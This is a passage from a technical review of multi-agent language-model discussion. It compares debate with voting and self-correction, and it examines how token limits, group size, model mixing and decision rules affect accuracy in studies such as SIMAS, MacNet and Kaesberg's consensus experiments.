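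Harder questions did not clearly change the result. On MMLU-Pro, discussion scored 60.8% and voting 62.8%, but three of the 23 models account for the whole difference. One of them, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 78% with a single answer, 70% with voting and 53% with discussion. These drops look more like a technical failure than a failure of reasoning.

Ferreira and colleagues also had the models write biographies of 40 computer scientists. Voting doesn't work on whole biographies, so they pooled the claims from three agents' final texts after discussion and compared them with the pooled claims from nine independent texts. A panel of other models checked the claims. Of those the panel could judge, 55.6% were right in the discussion pool and 64.6% in the independent pool. This is evidence about the accuracy of what agents write, but neither pool is a joint biography that someone could use.

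### Self-correction and unrelated text

Discussion gives an agent a second chance to answer as well as other agents' answers to read. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tried to separate these effects. Ten copies of a small model answered each question over three rounds, and the most common final answer won. After round one, the researchers gave the agents one of three things to read:

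- in *discussion*, each agent read its own previous answer and the answers of the other nine, with short explanations and stated confidence;
- in *self-correction*, each agent read only its own previous answer;
- in the *unrelated-text* condition, each agent read explanations that agents had written for entirely different questions.

All three conditions produced 30 answers per question. The maths questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of school problems with unusually large numbers, and the exam questions covered difficult subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

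| Questions and model | Single answer | Discussion | Unrelated text | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Maths, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Exam, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Exam, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Exam, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

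Self-correction beat discussion in every row, although both of Llama's differences could be due to chance. It also used far fewer tokens. On the maths questions, Qwen used 5,396 tokens per problem for self-correction and 18,240 for discussion. The number of output tokens was almost the same, so nearly all the difference came from input tokens.

The result for unrelated text is perhaps more damaging. Qwen on maths had by far the largest sample, at 1,017 problems, and there explanations of other problems led to better results than explanations of the same problem. The unrelated explanations were coherent and may have contained useful methods, so this condition does not isolate the effect of a longer prompt. But the result gives no sign that reading others' answers to the same question helped.

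These large gains from self-correction differ from the weak results in earlier studies. One reason is that the ten agents corrected themselves separately and then voted, so the method combines self-correction with voting. Voting cannot be the whole explanation, because in Ministral's maths discussions a vote after round one, before any exchange, scored 27.7%, while self-correction reached 48.3% after round three.

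The first prompt may also have lowered the models' scores, because it asked for an answer in at most four lines. When Bertalanič and Fortuna told a single Qwen agent to work carefully and let it write a longer answer, it scored 66.7% on the exam questions. This matched self-correction by ten agents and used 619 tokens per question instead of 6,170. On maths, the same change raised Qwen's single answer from 25.6% to 43.5%, still well below the 61.0% from self-correction. At least in maths, then, the benefit of revision seems to go beyond letting the model write more.

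The exam results are less stable than they appear in the table. Apart from Qwen's maths test, each comparison used the same 100 questions in three runs. When the researchers increased the randomness of Qwen's answers, self-correction on the exam fell from 66.7% to 60.0%, while discussion scored 61.7%, a difference within the range of chance. The experiment also did not include a vote over 30 independent answers, which would show whether self-correction is a better use of computation than generating new answers.

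A small test with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, gave a similar result on maths. Discussion scored 58.6% using 15,443 tokens per problem, while self-correction scored 63.0% using 4,904.

### When token limits decide the result

A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, and experimenters often also limit how much it may write. Discussion reaches the first limit sooner because its transcript grows with each round. An agent that reaches either limit may return an empty or unfinished answer, which the scoring script marks as wrong.

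Five reasoning models ran out of space in the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, and several agents' working soon fills the available space. Discussion initially trailed voting by 1.84 points, but by only 0.06 after the researchers reran the affected tests with more space. In one discussion on GPQA, Qwen3.5-27B rose from 24% to 82% in the rerun.

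A limit on output length produced the opposite error. Discussion at first beat voting by 3.2 points on GPQA, but the software had failed to recognise eight models as reasoning models and had cut off their reasoning. This lowered the accuracy of independent answers more, because agents in a discussion could finish sooner by relying on what others had written. When the models were allowed their full output length, voting scored 54.9% and discussion 54.3%.

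Bertalanič and Fortuna had a similar problem with Ministral. When they limited each exam answer to 350 tokens, 82.2% of the answers in the last round of discussion were unreadable. Discussion scored 40.7%, while self-correction scored 67.0%. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens reduced the difference from 26.3 points to 3.3.

Giving every method the same token limit can also make a comparison unfair. Hu and colleagues allowed each method up to 960 tokens per question. A single answer could use all of them, and each of three voters could use 320. Each debater had 192 tokens for an opening statement, 128 for a rebuttal and 64 for a closing statement, and a moderator had the last 192. On school maths, Ministral scored 90.7% with a single answer, 79.3% with discussion and 74.7% with voting. Hu and colleagues suspect that voting did badly because the voters' answers were sampled too randomly for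 arithmetic, which has nothing to do with the token limit. Debaters also had less room to work through a problem in any one statement than voters had in an answer. On questions that combine several facts, debaters typically wrote more than 400 tokens and voters at most 117, so discussion used several times as much computation under the same limit.

### Mixing different models

If copies of one model make the same mistakes, an obvious remedy is to use different models, as *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* proposes. In its experiments, discussion methods scored higher with a mix of two models than the average of their scores with each model alone. But a mix can beat that average and still do worse than the better model. Suppose a method scores 60% with one model, 80% with the other, and 76% with both. The mix beats the 70% average, but using only the better model would score higher. A vote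 among the same mix of models might also do as well as the discussion.

The older results of Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference between these comparisons. With worked examples, discussion among Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro averaged 78.7%, well above Bard's 63.7% and ChatGPT's 75.6% but about the same as Gemini Pro's 78.6% for a single answer. Without examples, the discussion led Gemini Pro by 76.9% to 74.4%. Li and colleagues report that mixing models did not improve accuracy in most of their cases.

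In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's discussion with a vote over nine independent answers, three from each model. Discussion averaged 88.4% accuracy and voting 89.4%. The gap was almost the same on a fresh set of questions. Giving more accurate models more weight in the vote increased voting's lead from 1.04 to 1.35 percentage points.

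Mixed teams were nevertheless better at recovering when most agents were wrong in the first round. They overturned the wrong majority 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. We would expect this if copies of a model tend to find the same wrong answer convincing. Using different models seems to improve discussion, but it also improves voting, because their errors coincide less often.

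Mixing models can help a lot even without discussion. Ferreira and colleagues found 19 combinations of team and task in which discussion beat the team's best member by at least ten points. Discussion gained an average of 13.5 points in these cases, while a vote over the same models gained 16.4, even though the researchers had picked the cases because discussion did well in them.

Discussion did better than voting in some cases. Teams of three strong models scored 0.44 points higher with discussion than with voting. Groups of five agents from four models, with the weakest model used twice, gained 2.8 points on exam questions. The second result was the only clear win for discussion among 20 combinations of team type and task, so it could be due to chance. Still, both findings leave open the possibility that stronger models or larger mixed groups benefit more from discussion.

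Giving agents different instructions is an easier way to add variety than using different models. In the ChatEval experiment, giving referees different roles seemed to help. Ferreira and colleagues found the opposite with 50 eccentric personas, including a pirate captain and a Soviet-era bureaucrat. When they used the three personas that each model represented most differently, average accuracy in discussion fell from 84.4% to 81.9%. Teams with three nearly identical personas did even worse, losing 7.3 points on common-sense questions. Having a persona at all therefore lowered accuracy, and variety recovered part of the loss. These personas were much less relevant to the task than ChatEval's critic or psychologist, so the experiment is weak evidence about well-chosen roles.

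### Reasoning models and causal questions

The strongest positive result comes from *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026), which used 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question states how some variables influence one another and gives the relevant probabilities, so a model can calculate the answer. Many of the causal relationships are implausible or use invented words, which stops a model from relying on common sense.

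Two reasoning models took part, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its much larger original. Their discussion was sequential:

1. One model, chosen at random, works through the problem and answers.
2. The other checks this reasoning for mistakes and gives its own answer. If they agree, the discussion ends.
3. If they disagree, the first model reads the criticism and either defends or changes its answer.
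4. If it still disagrees, the second model replies once more, and the script records that reply as the final answer.

With discussion, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 78.03% to 87.45% and Qwen3's from 84.16% to 89.41%. The gains were largest on counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different. On these, DeepSeek-R1 rose from 67.94% to 80.04% and Qwen3 from 71.53% to 80.35%.

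Vamosi and Forkert compared the answers after discussion with each model's initial answers, but not with a vote or with self-correction. Qwen3 alone scored 84.16%, so using its answers instead of DeepSeek-R1's would have given about two thirds of DeepSeek-R1's improvement without discussion. This does not explain Qwen3's own gain of five points, which might have come from a different model's reasoning or just from a check for mistakes. Having Qwen3 check its own answer with the same instructions could distinguish the two.

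The result is still useful evidence because this form of discussion uses little compute. The models agreed immediately in 93% of cases on the easiest questions and in about three quarters of cases on counterfactuals, so a vote using the same compute would have had only two or three answers in most cases. Formal causal questions are also close to the kind that theory suggests are well suited to discussion, because one agent can check another's calculation.

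Ferreira and colleagues tested compressed versions of the same two models on other subjects, with copies of each model discussing among themselves. Averaged over the four automatically graded tasks, Qwen3-32B scored 92.3% with discussion and 92.5% with voting, while the DeepSeek model scored 91.5% with discussion and 93.5% with voting. Three newer Qwen3.5 models did better with discussion than with voting, by one to three points. But a vote over nine of their answers was less accurate on school maths than a single answer, which is odd for such easy problems. The writing limit that distorted the first GPQA results may have affected these scores too.

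None of the experiments in this section used the largest commercial models of 2026. Ferreira and colleagues chose smaller ones partly because a model that already gets nearly every question right cannot improve much through discussion. Harder questions would solve that problem, but thousands of long discussions would be expensive. On school maths and common-sense questions, their largest model, Llama-4-Scout, did no better with ordinary discussion than with voting, and on exam questions it did one point better. These results are too little evidence to establish a trend with model size.

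### Discussing only when agents disagree

Vamosi and Forkert avoided most of the computation that discussion requires by stopping when the models agreed. Hu and colleagues examined a similar approach, which collects three independent answers and starts a discussion only if all three differ.

Llama's three answers all differed on 74 of the 300 questions that combine several facts. On these, discussion corrected 16 of the vote's wrong answers and changed two right ones to wrong. On the other 226, where at least two answers agreed, it corrected 31 and changed 35 to wrong. Discussing only the 74 gave an accuracy of 45.0%, compared with 40.3% for always voting and 43.7% for always discussing. Ministral reached 50.7% with the same approach, compared with 49.0% for always voting. The gains over the best single method are small and could be due to chance, but discussing only when all three answers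 differed also saves most of the computation of always discussing.

However, it misses 31 of the 47 questions on which discussion corrected Llama's wrong vote. Llama would score 56.0% if a system always chose correctly between voting and discussion, but that system would have to recognise mistakes on which most of the agents already agree.

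## Experiments that vary the number of agents

Du and colleagues found that larger groups did better at arithmetic, while Liang and colleagues found that extra debaters made translations worse. Later studies differ on the best number of agents. Among the studies Tillmann reviews, one recommends three agents, another gets its best results with four, and a third reports clear gains from three agents to five but little more up to nine. These systems differ in what the agents read and how they reach a final answer, so the best size for one may not suit another.

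Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind M3MAD-Bench, tried to isolate the effect of group size in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*. They ran all the agents in a group on the same model and had them discuss without a judge, vote or division of labour.

### One to eight agents in sequence

Their system, SIMAS, runs a sequential discussion as follows:

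1. The model writes a profile for each agent, with a personality, an area of expertise and a few beliefs about problem-solving, such as "Precision outweighs speed".
2. The shared history starts with only the question.
3. Each agent in turn reads the history and adds a message.
4. The agents go round twice more. Nothing leaves the history, so every turn starts from a longer text.
5. The first agent reads the whole history and writes the final answer.

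According to an appendix, however, the final answer comes from the last agent, whose personality is always "aggressive", so it is unclear which agent's answer was used.

The final writer reads three messages from each agent, for a total of six with two agents and 24 with eight. A single agent rereads its own three messages, which amounts to self-correction. Because there is no vote, an extra agent can improve the answer only through the text it adds.

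Li and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama-3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two of Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion). Most of the questions came from six subjects in MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Each subject had 17 questions, and each group answered them three times. The table gives the percentage of right answers for Llama-3.1-70B in four subjects.

| Subject | One agent | An intermediate size | Eight agents |
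|---|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | 58.82 | – | 25.49 |
| Abstract algebra | 52.94 | 45.10 (three agents) | 25.49 |
| College computer science | 56.86 | 45.10 (six agents) | 27.45 |
| Philosophy | 94.12 | 60.78 (four agents) | 74.51 |

With eight agents, accuracy in logic and algebra was no better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Confused reasoning could explain this, but so could final messages without a usable answer, which distorted several of the comparisons with voting. On general facts, Llama's scores ranged from 13.73% to 33.33% with no clear trend. In college physics, the paper gives two different peaks, 50.98% with seven agents and 60.78% with four.

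The two small models lost accuracy as the group grew, and Li and colleagues conclude that discussion needs a sufficiently capable model. Model size does not fully explain the losses, since Llama-3.1-70B also did worse in groups in all four subjects above. Qwen2.5-72B fared better than Llama and reached 86.27% in college physics with two agents.

The profiles make the effect of group size harder to isolate, because each added agent also brings new beliefs. In a side experiment on philosophy, Llama agents with beliefs scored 21.57 points lower than those without them, and Qwen agents scored 23.79 points lower. These effects are as large as many of the differences between group sizes.

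### Longer text or more speakers

A larger SIMAS group also produces a longer history. Models can overlook details in long texts, so eight agents might do worse only because there is more to read. To test this, Li and colleagues padded the history with neutral filler text so that its length was the same for every group size.

Li and colleagues ran the padded version with Qwen2.5-72B. In abstract algebra it scored 60.78% with two agents, 72.55% with four and 64.71% with eight. In philosophy it peaked at 98.04% with four and six agents, and in college physics it stayed at 72.55% from three agents to six and dropped at eight. Accuracy still varied with length held constant, and they infer that "coordination overhead", meaning redundant messages and conflicting lines of reasoning, causes the decline.

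The control rules out a simple effect of length, but neutral filler is easy to ignore. The padded text still contains far more argument about the question with eight agents than with two. The number of messages also grows with the group, so the test does not separate the effect of more speakers from the effect of more messages. Comparing four agents over six rounds with eight agents over three would come closer to isolating the number of speakers, because both groups would write 24 messages.

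The padding test was also not run on Llama-3.1-70B, the model with the steep declines, so it is unknown whether those declines would persist under padding. Li and colleagues report no single-agent score for the padded version, so the test provides no evidence that a group of any size beat one agent.

### How strong is the evidence for a rise and a fall?

Li and colleagues propose a general law that accuracy rises to a peak and then declines as a group grows. They apply it only to "sufficiently driven" systems, meaning those in which at least two group sizes match or beat a single agent. This condition excludes any curve that falls from the first added agent and never recovers. The predicted rise therefore comes largely from how cases are selected, and only the later decline remains to be tested. In the four Llama subjects above, none of the SIMAS group scores quoted in the paper reaches the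 single agent's score.

The samples are also small. In the padded algebra test, two agents got 31 of 51 answers right, four got 37 and eight got 33. The difference between four and eight agents is 7.84 percentage points, which is less than its standard error of about nine points, calculated as if all 51 answers were independent. The answers actually come from 17 questions asked three times each, so a single question that goes from right to wrong in every run lowers the count by three.

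A peak at an intermediate group size is also unsurprising. Even if group size had no effect, the highest of eight scores would by chance fall somewhere between the smallest and largest groups six times out of eight.

Llama's decline in formal logic is much harder to attribute to chance. Its right answers fell from 30 to 13, a drop of more than three standard errors if the answers are independent and about two if each question counts only once. This result supports a decline in accuracy as the group grows, but it shows no initial rise.

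Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with AutoGen, a software framework in which every agent sees the conversation and the speaking order can change. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy in abstract algebra reached 75.00% with four and five agents, then fell to 50.00% with six. In college physics it peaked at 70.59% with five. In philosophy it only declined, from 94.12% with two agents to 86.67% with eight. Scores of 75.00%, 50.00% and 86.67% are impossible with 51 answers, so either some answers were missing or the number of questions differed. If larger groups failed to finish more often, missing answers could explain part of the change in accuracy.

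The researchers also compared SIMAS with a single agent that reasons step by step and answers in one pass. This agent beat the best SIMAS group in abstract algebra, and its lead was wider on AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems. Li and colleagues attribute the groups' lower scores to broken chains of reasoning, and in one of their transcripts the agents drift to a different polynomial from the one in the question. However, the single agent had a different prompt, which asked for worked reasoning and assigned no personality or beliefs.

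They argue that better-organised discussions can beat a single reasoner, and cite earlier results on AIME 2024 in which Llama-3.1-70B scored 16.7% alone and 20.0% with either AutoGen or multi-agent debate. The test has 30 problems, so the gain was one more correct answer, six instead of five. On school maths, AutoGen raised Qwen2.5-72B's score from 75.13% to 81.80% but lowered Llama's from 87.33% to 85.21%.

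### Why more agents can hurt when all see the same question

Copies of a model that receive the same question have no separate evidence to pool. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that a discussion among them cannot contain information about the answer beyond what the question provides. Each message depends only on the question, earlier messages and chance, so an ideal reasoner with the question would learn nothing about the answer from the transcript. Real models are not ideal reasoners, and seeing another agent's working can help one avoid a mistake. But this benefit comes from extra computation, which independent attempts also provide. The proof does not cover teams whose members hold different information.

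*PACE* also derives a condition under which reading other answers lowers accuracy. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. Average accuracy falls if it starts above a ÷ (a + b). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, this threshold is 0.667, so one round raises an average accuracy of 0.5 to 0.55 but lowers an average accuracy of 0.8 to 0.76.

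The more questions agents answer correctly alone, the more right answers they can change to wrong ones during discussion. Llama's single-agent score in philosophy corresponds to 48 right answers and three wrong ones, so agents would have to correct wrong answers at 16 times the rate at which they abandon right ones to keep accuracy level. The model treats both rates as constant, so a larger group does worse only if its size changes them, for instance by putting more pressure on agents to conform.

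#### Less room to think

Reading can also take up space that an agent needs for its own reasoning. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, study simultaneous discussions in which each agent has a fixed number of tokens, W, for reading and writing together. If the question takes q tokens, fixed instructions take c, and each of the other agents' messages takes m, an agent in a group of n has this much left for its own reasoning:

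W − q − c − (n − 1) × m

In Nguyen and colleagues' school maths tests, the average question took 128 tokens, the instructions 64 and each message 320. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, an agent that reads one message from each of the others has 528 tokens left for reasoning in a group of five, and 208 in a group of six. Qwen2.5-7B typically needs about 260 to solve one of these problems. Nguyen and colleagues also measured how a single agent's accuracy depends on the tokens it has for reasoning. Their fitted curve gives about 87% for 528 tokens and 17% for 208, so adding a sixth agent would make every agent much less accurate.

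Adding agents also adds votes, which raises accuracy, but each extra vote helps less than the last when agents make the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors, n agents are worth n ÷ (1 + ρ(n − 1)) independent voters. With ρ = 0.5, three agents are worth 1.5 voters, eight are worth 1.8, and no group is worth more than two. Accuracy peaks where the benefit of another vote no longer makes up for the lost reasoning. If reading uses none of an agent's allowance, the theory predicts that there is no such peak and that the largest group is best.

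Nguyen and colleagues tested this with five open models, one to eight agents, and seven token limits from 1,200 to 6,500, using 500 questions for each of four tasks. Accuracy collapsed for large groups under tight limits. Moving the question to the end of the text, after the other agents' messages, changed accuracy by less than 1% on average, so agents losing track of the question does not explain the collapse.

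A single agent did at least as well as the group in 47% of 980 combinations of model, task, token limit and group size, and a vote without discussion did at least as well in 93%. Voting scored 42 points higher than discussion with a limit of 1,200 tokens, but less than one point higher with a limit of around 6,000. These results are better evidence for a peak than the SIMAS curves, and the researchers measured the mechanism separately. That mechanism probably does not explain Llama's decline in SIMAS, because Llama-3.1-70B can read far more than 24 messages.

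#### More agents, the same answer

When agents have enough room, extra ones may become redundant. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) examined this with up to 30 agents. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, who found that people pulling a rope each contribute less as the group grows.

The agents discussed simultaneously for three rounds, and their most common final answer became the group's answer. To keep prompts short, a script cut each message from another agent to 120 tokens. Bertalanič and Fortuna compared discussion with self-correction and with reading text about unrelated questions, as they had in their earlier study.

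Variety is measured as an effective number of different answers, which is 1 when all 30 agents agree and 30 when they all differ. The table shows results for 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Questions | Effective answers, discussion | Effective answers, self-correction | Accuracy, discussion (%) | Accuracy, self-correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult exam subjects | 1.12 | 1.21 | 57.9 | 58.7 |
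| Maths with large numbers | 1.79 | 6.10 | 26.4 | 28.2 |
| Graduate-level science | 1.15 | 1.29 | 31.8 | 31.3 |

All of the differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. Discussion was still more accurate than the vote after round one on all three sets, so these large groups became redundant but no worse. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the improvement to agents reconsidering their answers, because self-correction produced about the same improvement.

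The figure of 6.10 for maths overstates how much independent evidence the self-correcting agents supplied, because thirty agents can give many different wrong numbers and still fail on the same problems. When Bertalanič and Fortuna looked only at whether answers were right or wrong, even an unlimited number of self-correcting agents was equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, compared with 1.1 for discussing agents. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports a similar loss of independence in small groups. After twelve rounds, three discussing agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three agents reflecting alone.

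Agreement in such a group is therefore a poor sign of accuracy. All 30 discussing agents gave the same answer on 76% of the science questions. They were unanimously wrong on 48% of the questions, so nearly two thirds of their unanimous answers were wrong.

With 30 agents, mixing Qwen, Llama and Ministral raised the effective number of answers only from 1.12 to 1.34 on the exam questions and from 1.79 to 2.25 in maths. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) likewise finds that both voting and discussion have diminishing returns, and that using different models delays the point at which extra agents stop helping.

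### Networks that improve as they grow

*Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports steady gains in much larger groups. Its system, MacNet, arranges agents in a network whose links run in one direction and never form a loop. An agent at each node produces a draft (an answer, a program or a piece of writing). A critic on each link reads the draft from the earlier node and gives instructions, which the agent at the next node uses to revise that draft.

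The next agent receives only the revised draft, without the conversation that led to it. An agent with several incoming links first merges the drafts it receives, and the agent at the end of the network produces the final version. In the densest network, each node links to all later ones, so the last agent receives many drafts. But because it doesn't receive the conversations, the amount of text it reads grows in proportion to the number of nodes instead of the square of that number.

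Qian and colleagues enlarged the network from one node to 64. At 64 nodes, the densest version has 2,016 links, each with its own critic, making 2,080 agents in total. Average quality over four tasks rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, and they suggest about 16 nodes as a reasonable size. Majority voting with the same number of model calls gained only 0.9% and stopped improving at about eight agents.

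These gains are hard to compare with the losses in SIMAS, partly because they are averaged across exam questions, programming, software development and sentence writing. In the software task, going from one node to 16 made the output 7.5 times as long, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that longer drafts score higher on measures sensitive to length. In programming, a single agent solved 61.0% of the problems, and none of the six types of network, with about four nodes each, solved more than 55.5%.

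The exam scores are also odd because, with the same model, GPT-3.5, they ranged from 27.8% for one type of network to 68.8% for another. A single agent scored 35.4%, far below the 63.9% that Du and colleagues measured for ChatGPT. The low scores may reflect trouble extracting answers more than a lack of knowledge, and larger networks might score higher partly because they produce answers in a usable form.

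MacNet offers some evidence that combining many texts is difficult. Networks that send one draft to several agents generally did better than the same networks reversed, in which agents must merge several drafts. But large groups can still do badly when each agent reads only some of the others' messages. In *AgentsNet* (2025), agents solve coordination problems by exchanging messages only with their neighbours, and their success falls to near zero with 100 agents, although the problems also grow with the network.

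### What the decision rule and the reading load explain

An extra agent that repeats what the others said usually doesn't change the result of a vote. If one agent writes the final answer instead, the repetition gives that agent more to read and can make a mistake look better supported. Adding voters without discussion is the safest case, and in *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024) accuracy generally rose with the number of voters.

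| System | What each agent reads | How the final answer emerges | Effect of adding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent voters | the question | vote | rises, then levels off |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | shortened answers from the last round | vote | soon adds little |
| Nguyen and colleagues | answers from the last round, within a fixed allowance | vote | rises, then collapses if the allowance is small |
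| MacNet | drafts from linked nodes | the last agent writes it | rises, then levels off |
| SIMAS | every earlier message | one agent writes it | falls steeply for Llama, varies for Qwen |

On this reading, SIMAS does badly because its agents have a lot to read and a single agent writes the final answer. MacNet also has a single final writer but passes on less text, while Bertalanič and Fortuna's agents receive up to 29 other answers but vote. Nguyen and colleagues' results show that voting cannot make up for agents having no room left to reason. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) reach a related theoretical conclusion in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*. In a tree of agents where each takes the majority of a few reports and passes it on, weak evidence can either build up or fade until the answer is no better than chance. The outcome depends on how accurately messages carry information,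 how many reports each agent combines and how strongly errors are correlated.

Smaller experiments only partly fit this explanation. In *L-MAD* (2026), groups of two to five agents answer legal questions by ranked voting, and accuracy rises modestly as agents are added. In *Maestro* (2025), a selector chooses among the agents' proposals, and accuracy declines slightly beyond four agents.

*HyLaT* (2026) trains models to communicate through a mixture of text and internal numerical states. Its accuracy drops with more than three agents, as does that of a text-only comparison system. HyLaT's training had covered only exchanges between two agents, and adding 3,400 examples with four agents made the drop noticeably smaller. Some models may therefore do badly in larger groups partly because they were not trained in them.

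*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and organisation on work that requires planning and action. It found that coordination that does not suit the structure of the task lowers performance.

The systems in the table differ in their models, questions and prompts, so the pattern is only a hypothesis. A direct test could use finished SIMAS discussions to compare the first agent's final answer with a vote among all the agents' last messages. If the first agent's answer got worse as the group grew but the vote did not, the decision rule would be responsible. If both got worse, the problem would lie in the discussion, and the next step would be to limit how much each agent reads.

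## Experiments that vary the number of rounds and the decision rule

Two groups can hold the same kind of discussion and give different answers if one votes and the other talks until its members agree. Kaesberg and colleagues compared four ways of voting (simple, ranked, approval and cumulative) with three levels of consensus (majority, supermajority and unanimity). Three copies of Llama 3 took turns discussing each question, each with an expert persona the model had invented for that question. The agents could see only the messages from the last two rounds.

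Under the voting rules, the agents talked for three rounds before they wrote their final answers and voted. Tied votes could extend the discussion to five rounds. Under the consensus rules, a discussion could end in round one.

Three of the tasks were exams that mainly test knowledge: MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Kaesberg and colleagues classed three others as reasoning tasks. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. MuSR has long murder mysteries, and SQuAD 2.0 has questions about a passage that sometimes doesn't contain the answer. On average, voting scored 13.2 points higher than consensus on the reasoning tasks and 2.8 points lower on the knowledge tasks.

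*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) gives identical scores for these six tasks. It is a master's thesis about the same experiments, written in December 2024 and put online in July 2026, so it is not an independent replication. It adds a test on hard competition maths, shown in the last row below. The single agent reasons step by step, and the voting columns leave out approval voting. SQuAD scores measure word overlap with the reference answer, and the other figures are percentages of correct answers.

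| Task | 8B: single | 8B: voting | 8B: consensus | 70B: single | 70B: voting | 70B: consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |
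| Competition maths | 8.7 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 12.0 | 23.2 |

### Where the 13.2 points come from

The 13.2 points are voting's average lead with the 8B model, which led by 26.4 points on MuSR, 13.1 on SQuAD and 0.2 on StrategyQA when it used voting instead of consensus. The MuSR lead comes mostly from the 8B model's failure to follow instructions. It had trouble with the MuSR prompt both as a single agent and under consensus, while the 70B model did not. With the 70B model, consensus beats voting on MuSR by 1.3 points, and a single agent beats both.

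Only the lead on SQuAD appears in both models. Kaesberg and colleagues found that voting did better on questions the passage answers, while consensus did better on those it doesn't. A greater tendency for consensus groups to answer "unknown" would be enough to produce both differences.

Results on the maths problems, which the published paper leaves out, are also evidence against the advice to vote on reasoning tasks. With the 70B model, voting after discussion solved 12.0% of the problems, consensus solved 23.2% and a single agent solved 26.7%. Including maths as a fourth reasoning task reduces voting's average lead over consensus for this model from 4.4 points to 0.5.

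Consensus also has a smaller lead on knowledge tasks with the larger model, at 0.7 points compared with 2.8. The lead is clearest on MMLU-Pro, where consensus is ahead with both models, but even there the 70B model scored higher as a single agent.

Chance differences between rules are fairly large in this experiment. In a group of three, majority and supermajority consensus both require two agents to agree, so they are practically the same rule. They ended 80.0% and 79.3% of MMLU discussions in round one. But their scores with the 8B model differ by 3.5 points on StrategyQA, which suggests how much two runs of the same rule can vary.

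Voting groups also talked for longer than consensus groups, averaging 3.38 rounds against 1.42, because no vote could take place before round three. The poor maths result under voting might therefore come from the longer discussion rather than the decision rule. Letting some voting groups vote after one round, and making some consensus groups continue to three, would separate the two effects.

Approval voting often failed to produce a winner because agents tended to approve every answer. On MMLU, 59% of the discussions still had no winner after five rounds. Kaesberg also tried a judge, a new agent that reads the three final answers and writes its own. With the 70B model, the judge had the best score of any rule on StrategyQA (82.9%) and MuSR (64.2%), but not on GPQA or maths. Changing how much information agents were given when voting made little difference.

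### Independent drafts and limited reading

In these sequential discussions, later agents often just improved the first agent's answer. Kaesberg and colleagues tried two remedies on StrategyQA, using the small model:

- In *All-Agents Drafting*, every agent writes its own answer in round one without seeing the others'. Normal sequential discussion follows.
- In *Collective Improvement*, the agents also start independently, but they never hold a running conversation. In each later round they see only the solutions from the previous round, and all of them write at once.

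The paper reports that independent drafting raised scores by an average of 3.3 points, but its mean scores differ by 4.5 points, at 58.3% without independent drafting and 62.8% with it. The thesis gives the gain as 4.5 points. Collective Improvement, which is essentially simultaneous discussion, reached 65.7%, a gain of 7.4 points. This suggests that simultaneous discussion suits this task better than sequential discussion.

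Kaesberg and colleagues attribute the gains to more varied answers. They measured how similar the agents' final answers were on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Similarity fell from 0.888 to 0.870 with independent drafts and to 0.845 with Collective Improvement. But a prompt telling agents to be critical lowered it to 0.843 and raised accuracy by only 1.1 points. Variety seems to help less when it comes from an instruction to object than when it comes from separate attempts. Another prompt, which let agents share their reasoning but not their final answers, raised similarity to 0.916 and cut accuracy by 6.4 points.

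These experiments don't include a vote on the independent drafts before any exchange. Both remedies create those drafts in round one, so the gain may already exist before the agents read each other's answers. The comparisons at equal compute make this quite likely.

### Fixing the number of rounds

Kaesberg and colleagues tested discussion length separately by having three agents discuss StrategyQA questions for one to ten rounds before a simple vote. A line fitted to accuracy against the number of rounds slopes slightly downward, although accuracy jumps between rounds nine and ten. When they fixed the discussion at three rounds and varied the number of agents from one to ten, the fitted line sloped slightly upward. They recommend adding agents instead of rounds.

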